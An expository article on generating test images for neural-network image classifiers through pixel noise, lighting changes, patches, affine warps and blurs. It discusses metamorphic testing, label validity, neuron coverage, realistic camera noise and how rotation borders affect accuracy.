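# Pixel-level, affine and convolutional perturbations as test inputs for image classifiers: how natural the images are and how much they cover

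## Making test images by altering labelled photographs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as an array of pixel values, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "pizza" or "digit 5". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. To test a network, developers hold back some of the labelled examples from training, run the network on them and count the correct answers. Testers who want more images often make them by altering a labelled photograph, called the seed image. They apply a perturbation, which is a rule with chosen parameters that turns the seed into a new image.

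The simplest rules fall into three families. Pixel-level changes, such as adding noise or brightness, alter the values of pixels without moving them. Affine transformations shift, scale, shear or rotate the picture, keeping straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Convolutional filters, such as the common blurs, replace each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights across the image.

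### Why a fixed test set is not enough

The held-back images come from the same collection as the training images, so they tend to miss the same cases. In *DeepXplore*, an early and influential paper on testing neural networks, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a Tesla on autopilot that crashed into a trailer because the system did not recognise a white, high-riding shape against a bright sky. They wrote that the company's test set had never included such scenes. Taking more photographs helps only slowly, because rare cases are rare in the new photographs too and a person has to label each one. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) called collecting a large, representative and correctly labelled test set often unfeasible. Labelling is expensive enough that a separate branch of research develops methods for choosing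 the few images most worth labelling by hand. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) survey these methods alongside test generation in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*.

Altering a seed takes little work by comparison, and it can expose errors that the seed does not. Pei and colleagues tested a network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which outputs a steering decision rather than a class label. The network correctly steered left for a road photograph but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

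### The missing label and the metamorphic relation

Nobody had labelled the darker copy, so the tester needs another way to know that "right" is the wrong output. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, an oracle being whatever supplies the correct output for a test. Pei and colleagues avoided it by running several networks built for the same task and looking for disagreement. If one network outputs "left" and the others output "right", at least one of them is wrong. This method requires several networks and misses any error they all share.

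The more usual answer is metamorphic testing, which predates neural-network testing. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. The tester specifies how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way, and so does not need to know the correct output. A rule describing this behaviour is called a metamorphic relation. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) give the example of a program p that adds two numbers. For any a and b, p(a, b) must equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0), and a tester can check this without knowing any of the sums.

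For a classifier f, a seed image x and an altered copy x′, the metamorphic relation is usually f(x′) = f(x), provided the change is small. A tester can detect a violation without knowing the right answer for either image. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) uses the method for this reason, since labels would otherwise come from expensive manual annotation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) argues that the method is economical because a relation defined once can be used to check any number of automatically generated tests. If the seed is unlabelled, the test misses errors where the network gives the same wrong answer for both images. With a labelled seed, the tester can catch these errors by comparing f(x′) with the label.

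This method assumes that the seed's label still holds after the change. In DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues built to test steering networks, the number of errors found depends largely on thresholds the tester chooses. A car has no single correct steering angle, so they could not require identical outputs. Instead, they counted a violation when the squared error on an altered image, measured against the human driver's angle for the seed, exceeded λ times the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. They also excluded any change that moved the network's mean error by more than a second threshold, ε. With ε at 0.03, simple changes (blur, brightness, contrast and the affine transformations) produced 23,391 violations at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

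A classifier does not need the tolerance λ, because two labels either match or do not. The problem that ε addresses still applies, because altering an image can make the seed's label wrong. If a tester rotates a road scene by 30 degrees, for example, the seed's steering angle may no longer be right. Tian and colleagues excluded such cases because no automatic check could supply the new angle. They used ε to filter out changes that caused a large rise in mean error. Such a rise can mean either that the change made the labels wrong or that the network performs badly on rotated scenes, and the filter removes both kinds of case.

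The approach is still standard. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies it to image search, where the top results for an altered query should belong to the same category as the original query.

### Validity, naturalness and label preservation

Whether an altered image makes a fair test depends on three properties that are easy to run together.

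A test image is valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a picture of a car, which is invalid for an animal classifier even if it is a good photograph. Unlike a square-root function, which can reject a negative number, the classifier accepts any array of the right size and labels it as an animal.

Naturalness is how closely an image resembles what a camera would record in the intended use. In another of Riccio and Tonella's examples, a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic but still be recognisable as an animal, which makes the image valid but unnatural. Misclassifying it is still an error, but may be weak evidence of how the network behaves in service. Riccio and Tonella think that tests made with near-invisible pixel changes belong more to security work than to functional testing, because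 outside an attack such corruption would mostly require a broken camera. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, likewise hold that tiny adversarial changes rarely correspond to realistic failures.

A change preserves the label if the seed's correct label is still correct afterwards. Riccio and Tonella ran DLFuzz, a tool that adds noise to seeds, on house-number photographs showing the digit 5, and had two people look at each of the 100 results. The two agreed on whether 73 of the images were valid, meaning that they showed a readable digit, and judged 70 of those valid. Only half of the valid images still showed a 5, so the network's apparent mistakes on the other half may have been correct answers. The proportion of preserved labels would probably be higher for noise in general, because DLFuzz keeps only the images that the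 network labels differently from the seed, and an image whose true label has changed is more likely to be one of them.

Authors use "validity" differently, so the percentages they report are hard to compare. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, use it to mean that, for example, an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, and note that earlier authors called this realism. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), assessors judged whether each picture was a valid example of its class, which combines validity and label preservation in one question.

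### The data manifold and two kinds of coverage

Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has 256 possible values. This allows about 10^1888 different arrays, which together make up the input space. Nearly all of them look like television static. The meaningful images occupy a tiny part of the space, called the data manifold.

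The word "manifold" reflects the small number of dimensions in which meaningful images vary. Yuan, Pang and Wang illustrate this with a handwritten "1", simplified to a line segment. Its length and angle are enough to describe it, whereas the pixel array needs 784 numbers. Changing the length or angle within limits produces another "1", but changing the pixels at random destroys the digit. The usual hypothesis is that the images of one class form one connected region and that different classes, such as cars and cats, form separate regions.

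The number of altered pixels doesn't reliably show whether an image has left the manifold of natural images. In Yuan, Pang and Wang's illustration, erasing most of a "1" changes fewer pixels than rotating and rescaling it, but a person can still read the rotated digit and not the erased one.

Input-space coverage is the share of a domain's meaningful images that a test set represents. Yuan, Pang and Wang call it diversity and define it as the share of the manifold that the generated images reach. They define validity as the share of the generated images that lie on the manifold. A test set can be entirely valid and still cover almost nothing, as when it consists of a thousand near-copies of one good photograph. Nobody has a list of the meaningful images of cats, so any figure for input-space coverage depends on a model of the manifold.

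Neuron coverage is much easier to compute and measures something else. Pei and colleagues introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Code coverage itself is useless here: in most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed all of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, the small computing units of which a network consists. For a network with the set of neurons N, a test set T and a threshold τ,

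NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > τ for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for image x. (Pei and colleagues print "for all x", but their algorithm keeps a neuron on the list once any input has activated it.) In their worked example a picture of a red car pushes five neurons out of eight above a threshold of 0, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. The threshold is a choice, and the result moves with it; DeepTest uses 0.2, after scaling each neuron's output by the outputs of its layer.

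Replacing the network changes a test set's neuron coverage but not its input-space coverage. Pictures of static could in principle activate many neurons without representing a meaningful image, and Yuan, Pang and Wang warn that maximising the neurons' output ranges adds invalid images to the test set. Researchers have nonetheless proposed many variants of neuron coverage since 2017, most of which count some part of the network, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). Guo and colleagues note that coverage-guided generation assumes errors are more likely to turn up when tests exercise more of a model's behaviour.

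### One form for the three families

Write the pixels of an image in a single column, row after row, and call the column x. Each family then has a short formula. Take a strip of three pixels with the values (0, 90, 30), where 0 is black:

| Family | Formula | Example | New strip | Free numbers, 28 × 28 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | x + d | d = (5, −5, 0) | (5, 85, 30) | 784 |
| Geometric warp | W(t)x | shift right by one, black fills the gap | (0, 0, 90) | up to 6 for an affine transformation |
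| Filter | T(k)x | three equal weights of 1/3, black beyond the edges | (30, 40, 40) | 9 for a 3 × 3 filter |

W(t) and T(k) are matrices in which each row shows how much every pixel of the old image contributes to one pixel of the new image. Every row of T(k) contains the same few weights k, shifted by one pixel from the row before.

A rotation by the angle t sends the pixel at position (i, j), measured from the centre, to (i cos t − j sin t, i sin t + j cos t). That point seldom falls on the pixel grid, so the software interpolates by mixing the values of nearby pixels. The proportions of the mixture fill the rows of the matrix W(t). DeepTest and most image libraries use 2 × 3 matrices for affine transformations. These act on the coordinates, and W(t) represents the effect of such a matrix on the whole column of pixel values.

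Apart from clipping values that fall outside the permitted range, all three formulas either add a fixed column to x or multiply x by a fixed matrix. Contrast fits too, because it multiplies every pixel by the same number. The column or matrix doesn't depend on what the picture shows. For example, a half turn applies the same W(t) to every image, but it leaves an 8 as an 8 and turns a 6 into a 9.

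The families differ in how the result depends on the parameters. Noise is linear in d, so doubling d doubles the change. A filter is linear in its weights, so averaging two sets of weights gives the average of the two filtered pictures. A rotation is not linear in its angle, because the angle enters through sines and cosines. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) demonstrates this with a four-pixel image turned by 90 degrees at a time. Four turns restore the seed, whereas under a linear rule the fourth picture would be four times as far from the seed as the first.

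The difference matters when proving that a network's answer holds for every altered copy within some limit. The images made by adding bounded noise to a seed fill a box with flat sides, which a proof can describe exactly. Rotated copies lie along a curve, and the methods that Yuan, Wang and Su reviewed in 2023 could only enclose that curve in a larger region containing images that no rotation produces. Yuan, Wang and Su also count blurring among the difficult cases. This is consistent with filters being linear, because a tester usually sets the width of a blur rather than its separate weights, and the weights of a Gaussian blur, for example, do not depend linearly on its width.

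### From altered pixels to whole-image changes

DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, altered only pixels. It could raise or lower all pixel values by the same amount to imitate changes in lighting, place one small rectangle over the picture to imitate something blocking the lens, or scatter tiny black rectangles to imitate specks of dirt. It used the network's gradients, which give the direction of change that most affects the outputs, to guide each alteration.

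DeepTest followed within months and appeared at a software-engineering conference in 2018. Tian and colleagues sorted its nine image changes into three groups: linear (brightness and contrast), affine (translation, scaling, shear and rotation) and convolutional (blur, fog and rain). They took the affine group from image processing, where engineers use it to correct distortions caused by the camera's angle, and applied it in reverse to imitate other camera positions. The grouping has lasted, but its labels are imprecise. Rotation and averaging blur are also linear in x, just as contrast is. Two of DeepTest's four blurs, the median and bilateral filters, are not weighted sums with fixed weights, so T(k)x does not describe them.

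Later researchers considered affine and convolutional changes an improvement on altering separate pixels, because one rule with a few parameters changes the whole image. Yuan, Pang and Wang call such changes "more holistic", but add that they are usually limited and require domain knowledge, such as knowing that a traffic scene tolerates only a small rotation. They had reason to stress this point because they were introducing a rival method based on learned generators, but DeepTest's exclusion of large rotations supports it.

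## Pixel-level changes: noise, brightness, contrast and patches

In a greyscale picture, pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If a pixel has the value x in the seed and x′ afterwards, the four usual pixel-level changes are:

| Operation | Formula for one pixel | What the tester chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | x′ = x + d, with a new random d for each pixel | the standard deviation σ of d |
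| Brightness | x′ = x + b, with the same b for every pixel | b |
| Contrast | x′ = m + c(x − m), with the same c and m for every pixel | c |
| Patch | x′ = v inside a chosen region, x′ = x outside it | the region and its content v |

Each pixel gets its own independent random d, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. In the contrast formula, m is a reference value. With m = 0, the formula multiplies every pixel by c, which also makes the whole picture lighter or darker. Many image libraries set m to the picture's mean value, so only the spread around the mean changes.

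Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 255, so the software clips any result outside that range, which can change the operation. For example, noise can only lighten the black background of a handwritten digit, because clipping sets negative values to 0. With σ = 25, the background becomes about 10 levels lighter on average.

### Equal errors that look different

The mean squared error, the average of (x′ − x)² over all pixels, is a simple measure of how far an altered image is from its seed. Noise with σ = 25 has an expected mean squared error of 25² = 625 before clipping. A brightness shift of 25 also gives 625. Halving an image's contrast around its mean gives 625 if its pixel values have a standard deviation of 50, because (0.5 × 50)² = 625. A black patch over 4% of an image also gives 625 if the covered pixels all had the value 125, because 0.04 × 125² = 625.

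These four pictures look very different. Suppose the seed shows a plain grey wall with the value 120. The brightness shift raises every pixel to 145, so the wall is lighter but still plain. The noise makes neighbouring pixels typically differ by about 35 levels (25 × √2), so the wall looks grainy. If a viewer stands far enough back for each block of 10 × 10 pixels to merge into one, the grain almost disappears, because the noise shifts the average of such a block by only about 2.5 levels. The brightness shift still moves that average by 25. A limit on pixel error therefore fails to distinguish some changes that look very different to people, which is a problem for automatic checks that rely on such limits.

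### Choosing the change with the network's help

Random draws rarely find the changes that a network handles worst, so several tools use information from the network itself. DeepXplore, which compares several networks, climbs the gradient of the following quantity:

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the seed's class c, and the sum covers every network except network j, which the tool picks at random. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. Each step changes the image to keep the other networks' probabilities for c high, lower network j's probability for c, and raise the neuron's output towards its activation threshold. The loop stops when the networks predict different classes.

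An unmodified gradient step would change each pixel separately. Pei and colleagues wanted images that a camera could produce, so they modify the gradient before each step. For lighting, they average the gradient over the whole picture and use only the sign of the average to decide whether to brighten or darken the picture. For a blocked lens, they keep the gradient inside one rectangle and discard the rest, so the gradient also determines what the rectangle contains. For dirt, they pick several tiny squares and allow only steps that darken them. Riccio and Tonella call this effect blackout, but they describe it as raising the pixel values, the opposite of the rule in the DeepXplore paper.

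Pei and colleagues made networks disagree by changing only the lighting of images. From 2,000 randomly chosen seed images for each network, they obtained between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and between 827 and 1,968 on handwritten digits. These counts may include images darker or lighter than any the networks would receive in use, because the published algorithm keeps brightening or darkening an image until the networks disagree and sets no limit on the total shift.

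DLFuzz needs only one network. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, use the gradient of

(c₁ + … + cₖ) − c + λ(n₁ + … + nₘ)

where c is the network's confidence in its original answer, c₁ to cₖ are its confidences in the next most likely classes, and n₁ to nₘ are the outputs of neurons that the tool wants to activate. By default it uses four classes and ten neurons. It can pick neurons that earlier tests activated often or rarely, neurons with large weights, or neurons close to their threshold. The tool adds the processed gradient to the picture as noise and counts an error if the label changes. If the altered image raises neuron coverage and lies within a distance of 0.02 from the original, DLFuzz also keeps it as a starting point for further changes.

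DLFuzz uses the 0.02 limit to choose which images to alter again, but the images that cause errors can be farther from their seeds. On two of the digit networks, they were on average 0.27 and 0.28 away, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore's on the same measure. For ImageNet, the distances were between 0.010 and 0.017 for DLFuzz and 0.082 for DeepXplore. DLFuzz's noise is thus much fainter, but it lacks the structure that makes DeepXplore's lighting changes resemble a real event.

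A third tool, *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), adds random noise to images and uses the network only to decide which results to keep. It adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, a software testing method that randomly changes inputs and saves those that make the tested software do something new. TensorFuzz picks a saved image, adds noise and runs the network on the result. It saves the new image if the network's internal activations are more than a set distance from those for every earlier image.

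Noise accumulates because saved images are changed again in later rounds. Twenty-five rounds of independent noise with σ = 5 add up to noise with σ = 25. To stop an image from drifting too far, the tester can require every pixel to stay within a radius r of its value in the original seed. Recent fuzzers still work in much the same way. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes changing inputs by gradient steps or by uniform or Gaussian noise, and keeping those that activate new neurons.

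### Why independent noise looks unnatural

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the picture. Low frequencies make up broad areas such as sky, and high frequencies make up fine detail. For a row of N pixels with the changes d(1), …, d(N), the Fourier transform gives the strength of the change at frequency k:

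D(k) = Σ d(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

The power at that frequency is |D(k)|². If the changes are independent with mean 0, the products of changes at different pixels average to zero, and the expected power is Nσ² for every k. For a brightness shift b, the waves cancel at every frequency except k = 0, where the power is N²b². With σ = b = 25, as in the equal-error example, both changes have the same expected total power, 625N², but the noise spreads it evenly over N frequencies while the brightness shift puts it all at k = 0.

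Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) analyses a photograph of the Okavango Delta and finds that power falls with frequency as a power law with an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds an exponent close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. Researchers have known of the pattern since 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), and one explanation is that photographs are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law.

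With an exponent of −2, a photograph has a hundredth of the power at ten times the frequency, so noise with 1% of the picture's power at 5 cycles across the frame equals the picture's power at 50 cycles. The noise hides fine texture but leaves the broad shapes visible, so a person sees a grainy picture that is still easy to recognise.

Networks can depend on fine detail more than people do. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving patterns that people could hardly see. Networks trained and tested on these images still classified more than half of them correctly.

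The same researchers then tested whether a network that copes with noise also copes with other changes, using CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with standard corruptions at five strengths. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on simulated photon noise and from 54% to 83% on impulse noise, which alters scattered pixels drastically. But it lowered accuracy from 82% to 57% on contrast changes and from 90% to 72% on fog. The networks are from 2019, and these percentages are out of date. The proposed explanation is that training with noise makes the network ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. A contrast change around the mean rescales every wave in the photograph by the same factor, so most of its effect is also at low frequencies. A tester who uses only noise could therefore rate the noise-trained network as better and miss that it had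 become worse on contrast and fog.

But matching the frequencies doesn't make noise realistic. Yin and colleagues also generated random noise with the same average power as fog at each frequency and trained a network on it. Accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The shapes in a picture depend on how its waves line up, which the power at each frequency doesn't determine.

### Noise from real cameras

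Cameras produce noise of their own, so noise tests do correspond to something in the field. Gaussian noise of equal strength at every pixel is a poor imitation of it, though. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A sensor element that receives 10,000 photons on average will typically be off by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives 100 will be off by about 10, or 10%. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, describe the variance of the noise in unprocessed sensor data as

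σ²(y) = β₁y + β₂

where y is the brightness without noise. The two constants depend mainly on the sensor and on its ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. A tester who uses one σ for the whole picture sets β₁ to zero and leaves out the part that comes from the light itself.

Plötz and Roth photographed 50 scenes with four consumer cameras, pairing a noisy picture of each with a nearly noise-free one. The noise was significantly weaker than researchers had usually assumed. Several recent noise-removal programs had beaten an older one, BM3D, on artificial Gaussian noise, but BM3D beat them on the real photographs. Tests with artificial noise can therefore rank programs incorrectly, though classifiers may behave differently from noise-removal programs.

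The camera's electronics add further noise patterns. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) finds that the noise from reading out the sensor has long tails, so large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. In the model used by *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), all pixels in a row also share one random error, which produces horizontal bands.

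Most classifiers receive ordinary colour images, in which the camera has already filled in missing colours from neighbouring pixels, adjusted the tones and usually compressed the file. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) points out that this processing changes the noise so much that values measured on the raw data no longer apply. Errors at neighbouring pixels also become correlated, often because of compression, according to *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025). When neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, the noise has more power at low frequencies than independent noise of the same strength and looks blotchy.

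Testers can imitate much of this. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, a technical report without peer review, fit a model to pairs of clean and noisy smartphone photographs. The model mixes independent random values across neighbouring pixels and colours to make the noise correlated, then uses a table to convert each mixed value into an error whose size depends on the pixel's brightness. A noise-removal network trained on the result scored 0.72 decibels below one trained on real noise, the smallest gap among the artificial sources they compared. The method takes 10 milliseconds per full high-definition frame on a graphics processor, so testers don't need to choose plain Gaussian noise for speed.

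A tester without paired photographs could adapt the procedure in *LiteKD-Net* (2026). It approximately undoes the camera's tone adjustment by raising each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 2.2. It then simulates the sensor's noise on these values, including some leakage between neighbouring pixels. *LiteKD-Net* is about removing noise from images on mobile devices, and Song and Rodríguez Muñoz built their model to reproduce camera noise and film grain, so neither method comes from classifier testing. Their model leaves out the part of the noise that follows edges in the picture.

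### Lighting changes and obstructions

Because of the same tone adjustment, halving the light that reaches the sensor multiplies each stored value by about 0.73 (0.5 to the power 1/2.2). A pixel at 200 drops to 146 and a pixel at 50 drops to 36. Using the brightness formula to subtract 54 also takes the first pixel to 146, but it pushes the second below zero, and clipping then makes it black. Multiplying all values by a constant, which is the contrast formula with m = 0, is therefore closer to a real change of exposure than the brightness formula is. The difference hardly matters for small shifts. Neither formula can reproduce a shadow across half the scene or the glare of a headlamp, because both apply the same operation to every pixel.

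Moderate changes in brightness and contrast keep the label, since they preserve the order of the pixels from dark to light. Large changes can erase the object. If the object has a pixel value of 120 and the background 180, adding 150 raises both to the maximum of 255 and leaves a blank white area. Reducing the contrast to 1% shrinks the difference between object and background from 60 levels to less than one.

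Patches imitate the way objects in real scenes often cover one another, but the usual flat rectangle does this crudely. A hand or a leaf has its own outline and texture, and dirt on a lens is so far out of focus that it casts a soft-edged shadow. DeepXplore's single rectangle can look even stranger, because the gradient fills it with whatever pattern the networks respond to.

The greater danger is that a patch hides the evidence for the label. A patch over 1% of a street photograph can cover the only pedestrian in it. Handwritten digits in MNIST are white on black, so a black patch leaves no visible trace, and covering the left side of an 8 can turn it into a convincing 3. The risk rises when a tool searches for the most damaging position, because hiding the object is an effective way to change the network's answer, and the new answer may be correct. A tester who knows where the object is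 can keep patches away from it, but a seed image with only a class label doesn't include the object's location.

### What small noise leaves unchanged

Small noise usually preserves the label because people recognise objects from many pixels. Suppose an object covers 400 pixels and is 50 levels darker than its background. Noise with σ = 25 typically changes a single pixel by about half that difference, but it shifts the object's average by only about 1.25 levels (25/√400), so the object still stands out.

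Odena and Goodfellow relied on a similar property when they limited TensorFuzz to a radius of 0.4 around handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black background pixel can rise only to 0.4 and a white stroke pixel can fall only to 0.6, so the strokes remain lighter than the background. The same radius would not guarantee this kind of separation in a photograph where the object and its background differ by 0.2.

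Noise that a tool selects for its effect on the network is more likely to change what an image shows. Guo, Jiang and colleagues checked all 366 images that DLFuzz produced from digits and ImageNet photographs and found that none had changed identity. But Riccio and Tonella's assessors found that half of the valid images DLFuzz made from house numbers no longer showed the original digit. The two checks used different images and judges, so the first result doesn't carry over to every dataset.

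Even when the label stays correct, the new image adds little variety. Yuan, Pang and Wang observe that random noise hardly affects visual diversity. Noisy copies of a picture of a sitting cat never show the cat running, seen from behind or half hidden by a door. Riccio and Tonella add that tools which alter pixels depend on the quality of their seeds and may only produce images close to them. Noise mainly represents field conditions that cause noise in a camera, such as poor light, and plain Gaussian noise represents even these only roughly.

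### Noise as a worst-case test

Riccio and Tonella regard near-invisible noise as a matter for security testing, where part of this criticism does not apply. An attacker who can edit an image file can set every pixel and has no reason to imitate a camera, so unnatural test images are fair. The tester wants to know whether any change within a given limit alters the network's output, so the most harmful change matters more than the typical one. Harmful changes can be simple. Yin and colleagues reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs to less than 10% by adding a single strong wave pattern, although people could still recognise the content.

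It is harder to say how often such failures would occur without an attacker. Odena and Goodfellow compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers less precisely, in 16 bits instead of 32. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. Within the radius of 0.4, TensorFuzz found disagreements for 70% of the seeds it tried, and Odena and Goodfellow called these real errors that could have occurred in use. But the same number of random changes, made without using the network's activations to choose which images to keep, produced no new disagreements. This suggests that a camera's random noise would seldom trigger these errors, though a system that processes many millions of images might still make some.

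Noise can also expose numerical errors. In another experiment, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with an unsafe calculation. No image in the dataset exposed the fault, but in each of ten runs TensorFuzz found an image that made the program return "not a number", which marks a failed calculation. Random search never found one. A program should not fail this way on any image, so the failure is a bug regardless of the image's realism or label.

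Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to mislead it, can make the network less reliable in ordinary conditions. Yin and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network. It was more accurate than the normally trained network on noisy images, but less accurate on unaltered photographs (87% versus 96%) and foggy images (73% versus 90%).

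## Affine transformations: shifts, scaling, shear and rotation

Unlike a pixel-level change, an affine transformation moves the content of the picture. It sends the point in column u and row v to

u′ = au + bv + c
v′ = du + ev + f

Software stores the six numbers as a 2 × 3 matrix, written here as [a b c; d e f] with a semicolon between the rows. The table lists the matrix for each common transformation and the values Tian and colleagues used in DeepTest.

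| Transformation | Matrix | Values in DeepTest |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | [1 0 c; 0 1 f] | 10 to 100 pixels in both directions |
| Scaling | [a 0 0; 0 e 0] | 1.5 to 6 times in both directions |
| Shear | [1 b 0; d 1 0] | b from −1.0 to −0.1, d = 0 |
| Rotation by the angle t | [cos t −sin t 0; sin t cos t 0] | 3 to 30 degrees |

A horizontal shear slides each row sideways in proportion to its row number, which turns an upright rectangle into a parallelogram. Applying several affine transformations one after another is equivalent to applying a single one, because their matrices multiply into one matrix.

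Scaling, shear and rotation leave the point (0, 0) in place, and most image software puts that point in the top-left corner. The rotation matrix in the table therefore rotates the image about that corner, and after a 30-degree rotation the image fills only 58% of a square frame. Rotating it about its centre (p, q) also requires the offsets c = p − p cos t + q sin t and f = q − p sin t − q cos t.

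### Computing the new picture

For each pixel of the new image, software applies the inverse transformation to find the matching position in the seed and reads the value there. Moving the seed's pixels forward instead would leave holes. For example, doubling the width would send columns 0, 1 and 2 to columns 0, 2 and 4, leaving columns 1 and 3 empty.

Take a rotation of 30 degrees about the centre, and the new pixel at (10, 4), measured from the centre. Undoing the rotation gives the position

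(10 cos 30° + 4 sin 30°, −10 sin 30° + 4 cos 30°) = (10.66, −1.54)

which lies between four pixels of the seed. Bilinear interpolation mixes these four values and gives the closest pixels the most weight: 0.35 for (11, −2), 0.31 for (11, −1), 0.18 for (10, −2) and 0.16 for (10, −1). The software can also just copy the nearest pixel, which avoids mixing but makes slanted edges jagged.

Mixing neighbouring pixel values blurs the picture. A shift by a whole pixel needs no mixing, but shifting the strip (0, 90, 30) right by half a pixel gives (0, 45, 60), which has less contrast between neighbours. One-pixel stripes that alternate between 0 and 200 disappear after a half-pixel shift, because every new pixel away from the border becomes 100. A rotation moves different pixels by different fractions of a pixel, so it blurs some places more than others.

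A classifier that fails on a rotated picture may be failing because interpolation blurred it. One way to check is to rotate the seed by 30 degrees and then back. The result is upright, but the software has interpolated it twice and cut off its corners. If the classifier fails on this picture too, the angle is probably not the cause.

### Lost corners and invented borders

When a square picture turns inside its own frame, its corners leave the frame and empty triangles appear in the frame's corners. The part that still shows the picture is an octagon with eight equal sides. Let the frame have sides of length 1 and the octagon sides of length h. Each side of the frame then consists of one octagon side and two triangle legs, of lengths h sin t and h cos t, so h = 1/(1 + sin t + cos t). Subtracting the four triangles from the frame leaves

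1 − 2h² sin t cos t = 2/(1 + sin t + cos t)

A square seed image rotated about its center still covers 97.5% of the frame at 3 degrees, 92.7% at 10 degrees and 84.5% at 30 degrees. At 30 degrees, the software has to fill in the other 15.5% of the frame, and the same share of the seed image is lost.

Enlarging an image within a fixed frame adds no made-up content but can lose far more of the original. At six times the width and height, only 1/36 (2.8%) of the seed image remains visible. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, that is a patch of about 37 × 37 pixels, which becomes very blurry when stretched to fill the frame. The scaling matrix in the table keeps the top-left corner in place, so enlarging a road photograph this much would show mostly sky.

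The tester has to decide what goes into the empty areas:

- **Black** is the simplest choice. It suits handwritten digits on a black background, but in a photograph it creates dark triangles with long, sharp edges.
- **Reflection** continues the picture as its mirror image. The colours match at the border, but part of an object may appear twice.
- **Tiling** surrounds the seed with copies of itself before warping the whole canvas and cutting out the centre. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, use it and describe the boundaries as free of artefacts. A seam can still appear where opposite edges of the picture meet, such as sky against road.
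- **Cropping** keeps the largest upright square that contains only picture. After a 30-degree turn, this square covers 54% of the frame. Resizing it to fill the frame makes every object 37% larger, so the test changes the scale as well as the angle. A tester whose original photograph extends beyond the seed can avoid this by filling the corners from the surroundings.

Another option is to show both the seed and its altered copy through the same round window. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe using a soft-edged window to hide the borders in RAID, a dataset for comparing image-quality measures with human perception. The largest round window that fits in a square picture hides 21.5% of it, but rotating the picture about its centre then leaves no empty corners in view.

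The choice of border affects a classifier's accuracy. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 92.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly. After random rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 60.8% with black borders and 66.4% with reflected ones. Reflected borders therefore reduce the loss, but most of it remains.

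The border mattered more for networks that Engstrom and colleagues had trained on rotated and shifted pictures. They measured worst-case accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies every tested version correctly. A network trained with black borders scored 59.9% on black borders and 40.6% on reflected ones. A network trained with reflected borders scored 54.0% on reflected borders and 41.5% on black ones. The rotations and shifts always came from the same range, so part of what these networks had learned applied only to the kind of border they were trained with.

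Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the lost corners caused the errors. They placed the pictures on a larger black canvas before warping them, so that nothing left the frame, and used networks trained on such canvases. Random rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 73.6% to 46.6%, so missing content cannot be the main cause.

### What a moving camera does differently

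Tian and colleagues used affine transformations to imitate different camera perspectives and moving objects. Some affine transformations match the effects of real camera changes, apart from the borders and the blur. Rotating an image matches tilting the camera about its viewing axis, and enlarging it matches zooming in.

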